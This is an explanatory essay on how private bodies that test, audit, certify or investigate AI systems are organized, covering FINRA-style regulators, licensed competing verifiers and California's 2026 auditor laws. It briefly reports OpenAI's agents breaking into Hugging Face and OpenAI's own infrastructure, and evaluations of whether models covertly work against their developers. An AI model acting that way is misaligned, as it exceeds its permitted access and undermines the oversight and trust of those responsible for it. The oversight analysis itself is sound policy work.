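# Governance of Private Bodies That Oversee AI Systems

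## What private oversight bodies do and how they can be organized

A private oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organization outside government that tests, audits or certifies AI systems or their developers, investigates incidents, or keeps a public register. Other industries have long relied on such bodies. Accounting firms audit public companies, and independent laboratories crash-test cars. In AI the practice is new and mostly informal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests the developer ran or on assessors it picked.

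Governments have reason to look beyond their own staff because the people who understand the most capable models mostly work for the companies that build them, and those models change within weeks or months, far faster than agencies can write rules. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, call this the technical deficit of government. They also describe a democratic deficit, in which a company that decides alone which risks to accept is choosing values for everyone else. They believe one form of private oversight can close both gaps. Whether it can depends on how the oversight is set up, starting with the job the private body does.

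### The functions

Evaluators test the model itself by giving it tasks and measuring what it can do, preferably before the developer releases it. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way in June 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations up to September 2026, twelve of them partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. Testing an unreleased model does require the developer's permission. Developers also use outside testers for reasons that have little to do with oversight. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, mentions specialist knowledge and extra capacity during intensive testing.

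An audit covers the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. They define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In their view, a good test score alone provides little assurance of safety, because a thief can steal a model that passed every test, and a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

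In November 2026, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's assignment, like much of this work, combines testing with auditing. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, doubts that one organization should do both, because producing new facts about a model and weighing evidence that a company already holds seem to him to require different skills.

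Certification adds a verdict that has consequences for the developer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scheme in which a developer may opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorized. If the body finds that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer gains protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that a one-time certificate fails for a system that changes between measurements. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring.

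Some private oversight bodies investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, models that act on computers with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that took no payment, and the third works for Redwood Research, also a non-profit. OpenAI dictated the terms, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators concentrated on one week of a two-month episode. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal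 investigation and planned remedies (METR, 2026). METR proposes a more regular process, in which developers log all such incidents and independent researchers lead, or at least review, the inquiries into the worst, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

A more modest task for an oversight body is keeping a registry. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) presents a prototype that gives each AI system that writes scientific papers a permanent identifier and publicly records its underlying model and the human operator accountable for it. Journals could then reject or reroute papers by AI authors at submission. Journals would also provide most of the pressure to register, since operators have little reason to do so until a publisher requires an identifier.

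### Legal forms

An ordinary company belongs to shareholders, who may receive its profits and sell it. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, is a start-up of this kind. Brundage and colleagues expect for-profit and non-profit auditors to work side by side.

The members of a membership association, usually firms in the industry, fund its work and elect at least part of its board. The example that writers on AI cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a public agency.

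A non-share capital corporation has members but no shareholders and cannot distribute profit, so any surplus stays in the service. Its bylaws can reserve board seats for different groups of users. The term is Canadian (Americans would say nonstock or non-profit corporation), and the standard example is NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's civil air traffic control.

A legislature can also create a private body by statute, or recognize one that already exists. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

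These forms overlap. FINRA is a membership association, a corporation without shares and a body that federal securities law recognizes. One can therefore predict fairly little about a body's behavior from its form, so it helps to break the design into four choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who may take out profit or sell the body | Shareholders; members without shares; nobody |
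| Funding | Whose money keeps it running | Donations; fees from the companies under review; membership fees; a levy (a compulsory charge on the whole industry); taxes |
| Board seats | Who appoints and dismisses the managers | People with industry ties; people without them; users; government appointees |
| Legal power | What it can make a developer do | Only what a contract allows; grant or refuse a certificate that the law rewards; write and enforce rules |

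A body's answer in one row of the table does not determine its answers in the others. METR and FINRA are both non-profits but otherwise have little in common. METR is funded by donations, as its *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges, and enters a company only by agreement. FINRA is funded by the industry, has more public governors than industry ones on its board, and can discipline brokers that did not seek its oversight. Vidal and Monperrus propose another combination for their registry, which would be a non-profit funded by annual fees from publishers and universities, with a board that includes AI developers, publishers, databases and research-integrity groups.

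Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies fund shared testing tools, but not the people who define what "safe" means. They also treat access to models as a separate design choice, because an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what a company lets it see. They propose writing multiyear funding and model access into the same agreement, so that a developer cannot quietly withdraw either.

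### The chain of accountability

A private body that checks developers on the public's behalf must answer to the public. In a complete chain of accountability, voters elect a legislature, which passes a law stating what outcomes it wants and who may check them. A public agency, called the supervisor, licenses, approves, inspects or can overrule the private oversight body. The private body examines the developer, which must correct what the body finds. Each link is enforced by the power to take something away, whether a seat in the legislature, an agency's budget, a license or a certificate. American securities regulation has the complete chain, running from Congress to the SEC, then to FINRA and the broker. Under two California laws of September 2026, a state agency will supervise AI auditors.

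Hadfield and Freedman mainly emphasize the license. They argue that only government can set a minimum standard that binds every company, decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and grant or withdraw overseers' licenses. In their view, the power to withdraw a license distinguishes accredited oversight from an industry policing itself. The Hugging Face inquiry lacked most of this structure. OpenAI chose to let the investigators in and set their terms, and they had no public agency to support them when the company set limits.

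A private body's power over developers is easy to neglect, but an accurate finding has no effect if nobody can make the developer act on it. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Federal supervision of private bodies can also be a problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of federal agencies. If so, any private body under a federal supervisor inherits the problem, because partisan pressure on the agency can reach the body through its license.

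### Three ways the chain fails

Capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to soften this year's report. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that people who commented to the agency raised this worry. Small assessors are at greater risk, and many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* explains. A captured overseer may also be strict, if strictness suits large companies. Bogen and her colleagues warn of "regulatory moats", requirements that protect established developers from newcomers.

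An overseer abuses its power when it uses its authority for ends outside its mandate, such as favoring one developer or punishing another. Public agencies can do this as easily as private bodies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to the federal government's framework for evaluating frontier models because officials would not reveal which companies it covers, what criteria they apply, or which "trusted partners" can get early access. Such secrecy would make favoritism very hard to detect, though it does not prove that any has occurred.

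An overseer can also be honest and have adequate powers but lack the skill or money to do the job. This is already a problem in AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector.

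The remedies for some problems make others worse. Industry money would pay for skilled staff but would increase the risk of capture. A stronger legal mandate helps against an uncooperative developer but gives a bad overseer more power to abuse.

### Why 2026, and the five positions

The question became pressing in 2026 because governments and developers began committing to outside oversight before anyone had settled its form. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary regime under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA. Days after his proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI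 Models* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing a similar plan. In September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted in November that the mandatory federal proposals had yet to become law. On December 3 six companies agreed under the voluntary White House Accord to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

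There are five competing views on how to organize oversight. Hassabis and others favor a single regulator that the industry funds and a public agency supervises. Hadfield and Freedman want government to license several competing verifiers, which they call independent verification organizations (IVOs), and to revoke the license of any that loses its independence or falls behind the technology. A third model is a non-profit corporation that its users fund and govern, such as the proposed registry of AI authors, a small example. A fourth is voluntary review, as in the Accord, where developers choose their own auditors and no law requires them to act on the results. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues for direct public control, with self-regulatory organizations playing a narrow role but not replacing public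 oversight.

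## One industry-funded regulator supervised by a public agency

The case for a "FINRA for AI" begins with competition between developers. A company that tests its model for longer releases it later, and may lose customers and investors to rivals that did not wait. Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, gives two examples in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for its new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut its testing time. A binding rule for every frontier developer would remove the disadvantage of being cautious. Developers can't easily agree on such a rule because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Congress can make an exception for a supervised body, as it did for brokers.

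Supporters also want a private body to write the rules because it could pay experts what they earn in industry. Thomas estimates in his second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could let an ordinary agency pay such salaries, collect its budget from industry and skip the usual rulemaking timetable. But Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations in securities, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. He also argues that a private board is now more independent than a federal commission, because the president can dismiss the commission's leaders at will.

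### Four versions of the plan

Thomas published his first article in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) named the idea the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Under Google's proposal, an outside auditor would at first check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, and the developer would attest before each major release that it had. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had standards for them. Developers could plan their corrections before the auditor finalized a report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence.

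In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would test models from the outset. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

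By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop became public the same week. The proposed regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger role in setting safety standards, Claims Journal reported. Officials had not yet decided what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

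These plans share an institutional form but differ considerably on what the institution would do. Hassabis's body could eventually keep a model off the market, while Google's would mostly receive audit reports for some time. Thomas is the only one of the four to work out rulemaking and enforcement in any detail.

### From draft rule to appeal

FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership, since a brokerage firm cannot trade securities for customers unless it joins. FINRA's staff draft rules on subjects such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of employees. Major revisions go through public comment and need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers,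 suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. According to Thomas, FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

The electricity grid has a similar arrangement with a weaker supervisor. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for power companies, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas explains that FERC cannot impose any consequence if NERC's response is inadequate. Securities law, by contrast, lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises.

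Thomas would give the supervisor of an AI regulator both powers. It could request a rule on a named subject by a legal deadline, as FERC can order a standard, and impose its own rule if the response fell short. He expects that an SRO left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The prospect of a rule drafted by outsiders gives developers a reason to keep writing them. To prevent a partisan supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to the SRO's assigned subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

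A hypothetical rule on cyber capability illustrates how the supervisor and the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would make rules together. The supervisor learns that new models can break into company networks without human help. After taking public comment, it asks the SRO for a testing rule within 90 days. The SRO's technical staff draft the rule with engineers on loan from developers. The draft requires developers to test each new model before using it, even internally, on a fixed series of break-in tasks in an isolated copy of a corporate network. If the model completes more than a fifth of the tasks, the developer must add safeguards and show that skilled testers cannot get around them. The SRO's board votes for the draft, and after another round of public comment, the supervisor tightens one definition and approves it. If the SRO had missed the deadline or submitted a rule with no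 real requirements, the supervisor could have written its own.

A year later, examiners who had no part in designing the test visit a developer. They find that its engineers worked with a new model for two months before anyone ran the tasks. The developer says this was research and the rule did not apply. Under Thomas's design, most such disputes would end in a settlement, perhaps with extra tests and closer monitoring. If the developer won't settle, the SRO holds a formal hearing, and a developer that loses can appeal to the SRO's board, the supervisor and then a federal court. For a major violation, the supervisor can itself suspend the model or impose a large fine. By this time the newest models may complete every task, so the test can no longer be used to compare them. The SRO replaces the tasks at once, using a fast track like FINRA's, and the supervisor has a period in which it can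 undo the change.

The hardest case for this system is probably an appeal against a blocked release. A model kept off the market during the appeal may be obsolete by the time the developer wins, but allowing sales in the meantime may let the harm that the rule was meant to prevent happen before the court decides. Thomas does not settle whether sales should be allowed during an appeal. The Cato Institute would have Congress set deadlines for review in advance and decide whether a developer may deploy with temporary safeguards while an appeal is pending.

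### Who falls under the rules

Thomas would begin with any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (the calculations used in training). Only a handful of models on the market exceed that number. Google would accept the figure as a placeholder but considers it a poor guide to risk, because it includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Google wants a threshold based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, but someone would have to run those benchmarks to find out whether a model needs further testing, while a developer already knows how much computation it used.

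They also disagree about who should change the threshold. Hassabis would leave the benchmarks to the new body. Google would let either the body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, develop the permanent standard. Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold, because it determines who pays the costs and who votes on the rules, and established developers would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. He seems right, since the body would have perhaps a dozen members and a small change in the threshold could decide whether a rival has a vote. Thomas would also let the supervisor name individual companies that had clearly arranged their affairs to stay outside the body.

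Foreign developers are harder to cover. Hassabis says the tests could apply to any frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights can be downloaded. Thomas would bind foreign companies to the SRO's rules without giving them votes or board seats, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that some tests require. He would enforce the rules through American cloud companies and resellers, which could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the version sold in the US.

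No such intermediary controls a model that people can download and run themselves, and the model's developer has little reason to cooperate. Thomas therefore puts the burden on whoever deploys the model in the US. The supervisor, not the SRO, would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

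This would reach businesses much better than individuals, as Thomas admits, though he believes businesses account for most use and much of the risk. It would do nothing about a model that a foreign government builds for its own military, as Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI*. Google's long-term answer is reciprocity, in which other governments accept models that the FARO has verified. But Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry judge international standards.

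### Which agency should supervise

Bessent's plan named the SEC, which has supervised self-regulatory organizations since 1934. But the SEC has neither the technical staff nor the clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Google suggested the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury or Energy. Thomas argues that Commerce leans towards industry, the Treasury is remote from the technology, and Energy has no regulatory culture and would treat every question as an energy question.

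He nonetheless settles on Commerce, because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models. He would separate CAISI's testing of unreleased models from NIST, which does not regulate, and build the new supervisor around that testing. In April he had wanted a new agency and no change to CAISI. By July he thought a new agency might take years, and that formal independence no longer mattered much in choosing a supervisor.

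CAISI would need to grow a great deal. Its operating budget is $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year just for the work the administration's AI action plan assigns it, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Its director resigned in July after about three months. Industry money would solve the SRO's staffing problem but not CAISI's. This is a serious problem for Thomas's scheme, which relies on the supervisor's threat to write a rule if the SRO doesn't. That threat isn't credible if the agency can't design a cyber test, and such an agency would also struggle to tell a good draft from a weak one.

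### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* reports, citing Politico, that FINRA plays little part in approving new investment products. An AI regulator, by contrast, would exist largely to examine new products before release. Thomas wants checks before release because the worst harms from AI may be irreversible and largely impossible to compensate. This is a good reason to check models early, but FINRA's record provides little evidence that a private body can do so quickly and well.

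The two industries also differ in size. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and depends little on any one of them, while an AI regulator would depend on a few very powerful companies. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power. He would respond by protecting whistleblowers, giving independent members a majority on the board, and charging computing providers instead of collecting fees directly from developers. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, among which a fraudster such as Bernie Madoff could hide. I think both points can hold, because a small industry may be easier to inspect but still harder to discipline.

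FINRA's enforcement record has also drawn criticism. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than meet their obligations. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved the "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year FINRA could apply it. FINRA had applied it to none. Thomas expects AI developers to push for tougher enforcement, because each of them gains when a costly rule is enforced against a rival. This may be optimistic, since a handful of companies that meet constantly could also learn not to press for enforcement against each other. His other safeguard looks stronger. The supervisor could penalize the SRO for neglecting its duty, or take action against a developer directly.

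The Cato Institute accepts much of the case for private expertise but expects a single regulator to become, in effect, a federal agency. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges led. Self-regulation then fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects the same pressure in AI, because a body that can block a release worth billions of dollars will attract close federal control. That control would bring the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, and courts may require such control anyway.

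Thomas wants a strong supervisor from the start. He would limit its edits so that experts write the first draft, and the SRO could still pay market salaries under closer supervision. The history can also support him, since Cato calls some of the SEC's expansion justified, and FINRA still writes rules and examines brokers under the tighter regime.

Cato's alternative is a set of "mini-FINRAs", each limited to one kind of risk. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would test and audit, but an agency would make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or promptly review it before it took effect. This would keep standard-setting, investigation and judgment from being concentrated in one organization. Thomas partly addresses this concern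 by separating the staff who design tests from those who enforce them. Cato's division by risk is also awkward for frontier models, because one general model can pose both cyber and biological risks and would have to satisfy several bodies. Cato's plan still relies on a central authority, CAISI, to define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for everyone.

The need for secrecy in overseeing AI has no close parallel in brokerage regulation. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. Google proposes security clearances for the body's staff, and Hassabis proposes bringing in federal agencies and the national laboratories for the sensitive tests. Those measures control who sees the findings, but they would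 still leave much valuable material in one place.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that anyone yet knows how to measure what the regulator would regulate. Benchmarks stop being informative once models master them, and published results often omit their uncertainty. Hassabis's quarterly updates and secret tests would help with stale benchmarks and with developers who train to the test, but they would not show that a high score predicts danger outside the laboratory. A regulator can begin work with imperfect tests, but making market access depend on them would be rash until researchers have established that link.

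Some critics object to the narrow remit. *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, published by Tech Policy Press, complains that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas readily agrees that his SRO would ignore job losses and copyright, and he wants it to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Google would leave most everyday harms to existing or amended law.

 

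People who otherwise like the idea disagree about Hassabis's proposal for a voluntary start. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for it, but wanted a clear, precise plan for making review compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, supports a voluntary start in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026). There is a precedent in broker regulation, where Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. Hoefer would let the AI body begin voluntarily and build its tests. If Congress later made membership compulsory, he would have the law expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it.

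### What became of the administration's plan

In May, before Bessent's plan appeared, Trump scrapped an order that would have required an extended government review of models. He did so after a last-minute call from his adviser David Sacks, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, was unhappy with the decision. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily disable its newest models, and developers complained that officials were improvising. Bessent's plan offered them more predictability. In July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

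Over the summer, officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order could have created only part of what Thomas describes, because compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute. He thinks the president could still sponsor a voluntary forerunner under the Defense Production Act and favor its members in federal purchasing.

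Opposition grew in August. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about the regulator in a call with Trump, according to TNW. Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, but he now mocked the proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driver's licenses. He preferred something like the film industry's voluntary ratings. Several technology executives had praised Hassabis's essay, but none of the largest AI companies formally endorsed the White House plan.

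By September Bessent had shifted his emphasis, telling a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers liable for what they build and warning against letting large laboratories capture their regulators, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. On September 29 the White House instead chose the voluntary Accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism and which Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

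Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the SEC, in charge of a new task force on AI. Clayton knows the FINRA model well, but he has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas in circulation. By then the administration had neither adopted the plan nor publicly withdrawn it. Clayton's task force is due to report within 120 days of its creation in early October, or by about the start of February 2027.

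## Several competing verifiers licensed by government

When a single regulator's tests stop working, every developer has to wait for that regulator to replace them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed splitting the work among several private regulators. Government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. These regulators would write the detailed requirements and compete for clients, because every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them but could choose which.

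Elected officials would thus decide how much risk the public should bear, and specialists would work out how to check that developers stay within that limit. Hadfield later defended the same division of labor with Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such licensed verifiers, or IVOs. But developers need a reason to hire a verifier. Clark and Hadfield would require them to, while Dean Ball and Fathom would offer them something in return. Most of the differences between the laws and bills of 2026 result from this choice.

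### Why competition might improve the tests

Suppose the law bars models from giving untrained people meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. One verifier has biologists question each model, which takes six weeks. A rival develops an automated test that takes four days and catches harmful answers the biologists missed. Developers want to release sooner, so the rival gains clients, and the first verifier must improve its method or lose business. A monopoly regulator could adopt the same test, but it would not lose clients if it delayed.

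Another argument for having several verifiers is that nobody knows which methods work best. Ball takes no position on which do, and wants different approaches "put into trial and competition with one another". Under his framework, government could authorize as many private bodies as it saw fit, and they would differ in cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He also expected the problem to keep changing, which means that whoever writes the tests has to revise them constantly. In 2025 he estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by roughly 400% a year and that an expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much within 12 months, putting it within reach of many more people.

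Competition also makes it easier to dismiss a bad overseer. A supervisor can close one verifier out of five and send its clients to the others, but if it closes the only regulator, nobody is left to do the work.

This design is weak because developers choose their own verifiers. A developer can prefer a verifier because its tests are faster and more accurate, or because they are easy to pass. In Clark and Hadfield's scheme, the government guards against lax verifiers by measuring outcomes, and a verifier whose clients cause too many accidents would lose its license. That could work well for self-driving cars, whose crashes an agency can count. But the goal for frontier models is to prevent any catastrophe, and a careless verifier might go years without one among its clients. The government would then have to judge verifiers' methods in advance, which requires much of the technical skill that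 the scheme was meant to let it do without.

Having several verifiers helps a little here. If two test the same model and only one finds a dangerous ability, the supervisor learns something about the other's methods. A single regulator provides no such comparison. But someone has to order the second test, because a developer that has just passed has no reason to pay for another.

### Ball's bargain

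Ball's opt-in scheme would shield developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. If legislators also wanted the private bodies to police algorithmic bias, Ball would have them add protection from civil rights claims. Each new duty would thus come with a new legal benefit, and the private system would have to compete with the existing one, in which developers face lawsuits without these protections.

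This only works if developers fear liability. A company that expects to win most lawsuits, or to settle them cheaply, gains little by submitting to a stricter standard. The bargain can also hurt people outside it, because someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model might have nobody left to sue but the customer, who may be anonymous or bankrupt. Ball answers that the public gets better precautions in exchange, but whether that is a good trade depends on how demanding the certification requirements are.

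He wants the private bodies to examine companies more than individual models. He points out that developers change their models' weights almost every week, and that thresholds based on a model's original training missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. A body that oversees the whole company can look at its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. It might also pass safety information between rivals that could break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

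Competing bodies could keep lowering their standards to attract clients. To prevent this, Ball would have government license only bodies that are technically credible and independent of industry, review them periodically, and revoke the license of any that ignored its clients' violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection even if certified, so buying a certificate from the most lenient body would not guarantee immunity.

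These safeguards are sensible, but they depend heavily on the supervisor. A developer's recklessness is usually discovered after the harm, and a periodic review catches a lax verifier only if the reviewers can recognize a weak test. Developers would watch each other more closely if they lost their own protection when their verifier lost its license. A cautious company would then have a reason to avoid a verifier that certifies careless ones.

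### What happened to the bargain in California

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework, and Fathom took a similar plan to the California legislature. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. As introduced, the bill contained the fullest form of Fathom's model and called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The state's attorney general would have designated them for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, and they would have set safety standards and certified models and applications. Certification could have protected a developer in a civil lawsuit by creating a legal presumption, as LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* explains.

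Legislators then removed most of the regulatory structure. By January 2026 the bodies had become IVOs under a new state commission. One version, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed, would have let auditors assess a system against an "advanced safety standard" as well as existing law. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no commission, no advanced standard and no presumption in favor of the developer. This reduced version passed its final Senate vote 37 to 0.

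The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, addresses lawsuits in one sentence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An analysis on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the sentence covers only the fact of an audit, whatever its result, so a plaintiff might also use an audit to show a jury that the auditor had warned the company about the defect that later caused the harm.

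A developer could probably already offer an audit as evidence of care under the ordinary rules, so the reward for volunteering is much smaller than Ball proposed. So far, California has done more to organize the supply of verifiers than to create demand for them.

### California's two tiers

Newsom signed a second law on the same day. Together, the two laws create a basic tier that all AI auditors must join and a higher tier they may apply for. Both laws cover AI auditing generally, not just audits of frontier developers.

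The basic tier is a public register. Starting January 1, 2029, the second law bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency and paying an annual fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls or processes an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants list the laws they audit under, any accreditations they hold and their standard procedures, according to Mondaq. Auditors must follow conflict-of-interest rules, and each report must give the audit's scope, results and limits and suggest remedies for what it found. The public will also be able to report auditor misconduct through the register.

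Registration lets a client find out who an auditor is and lets the state remove a dishonest one. It provides much less assurance that the auditor can test a frontier model, because applicants mostly submit descriptions of themselves.

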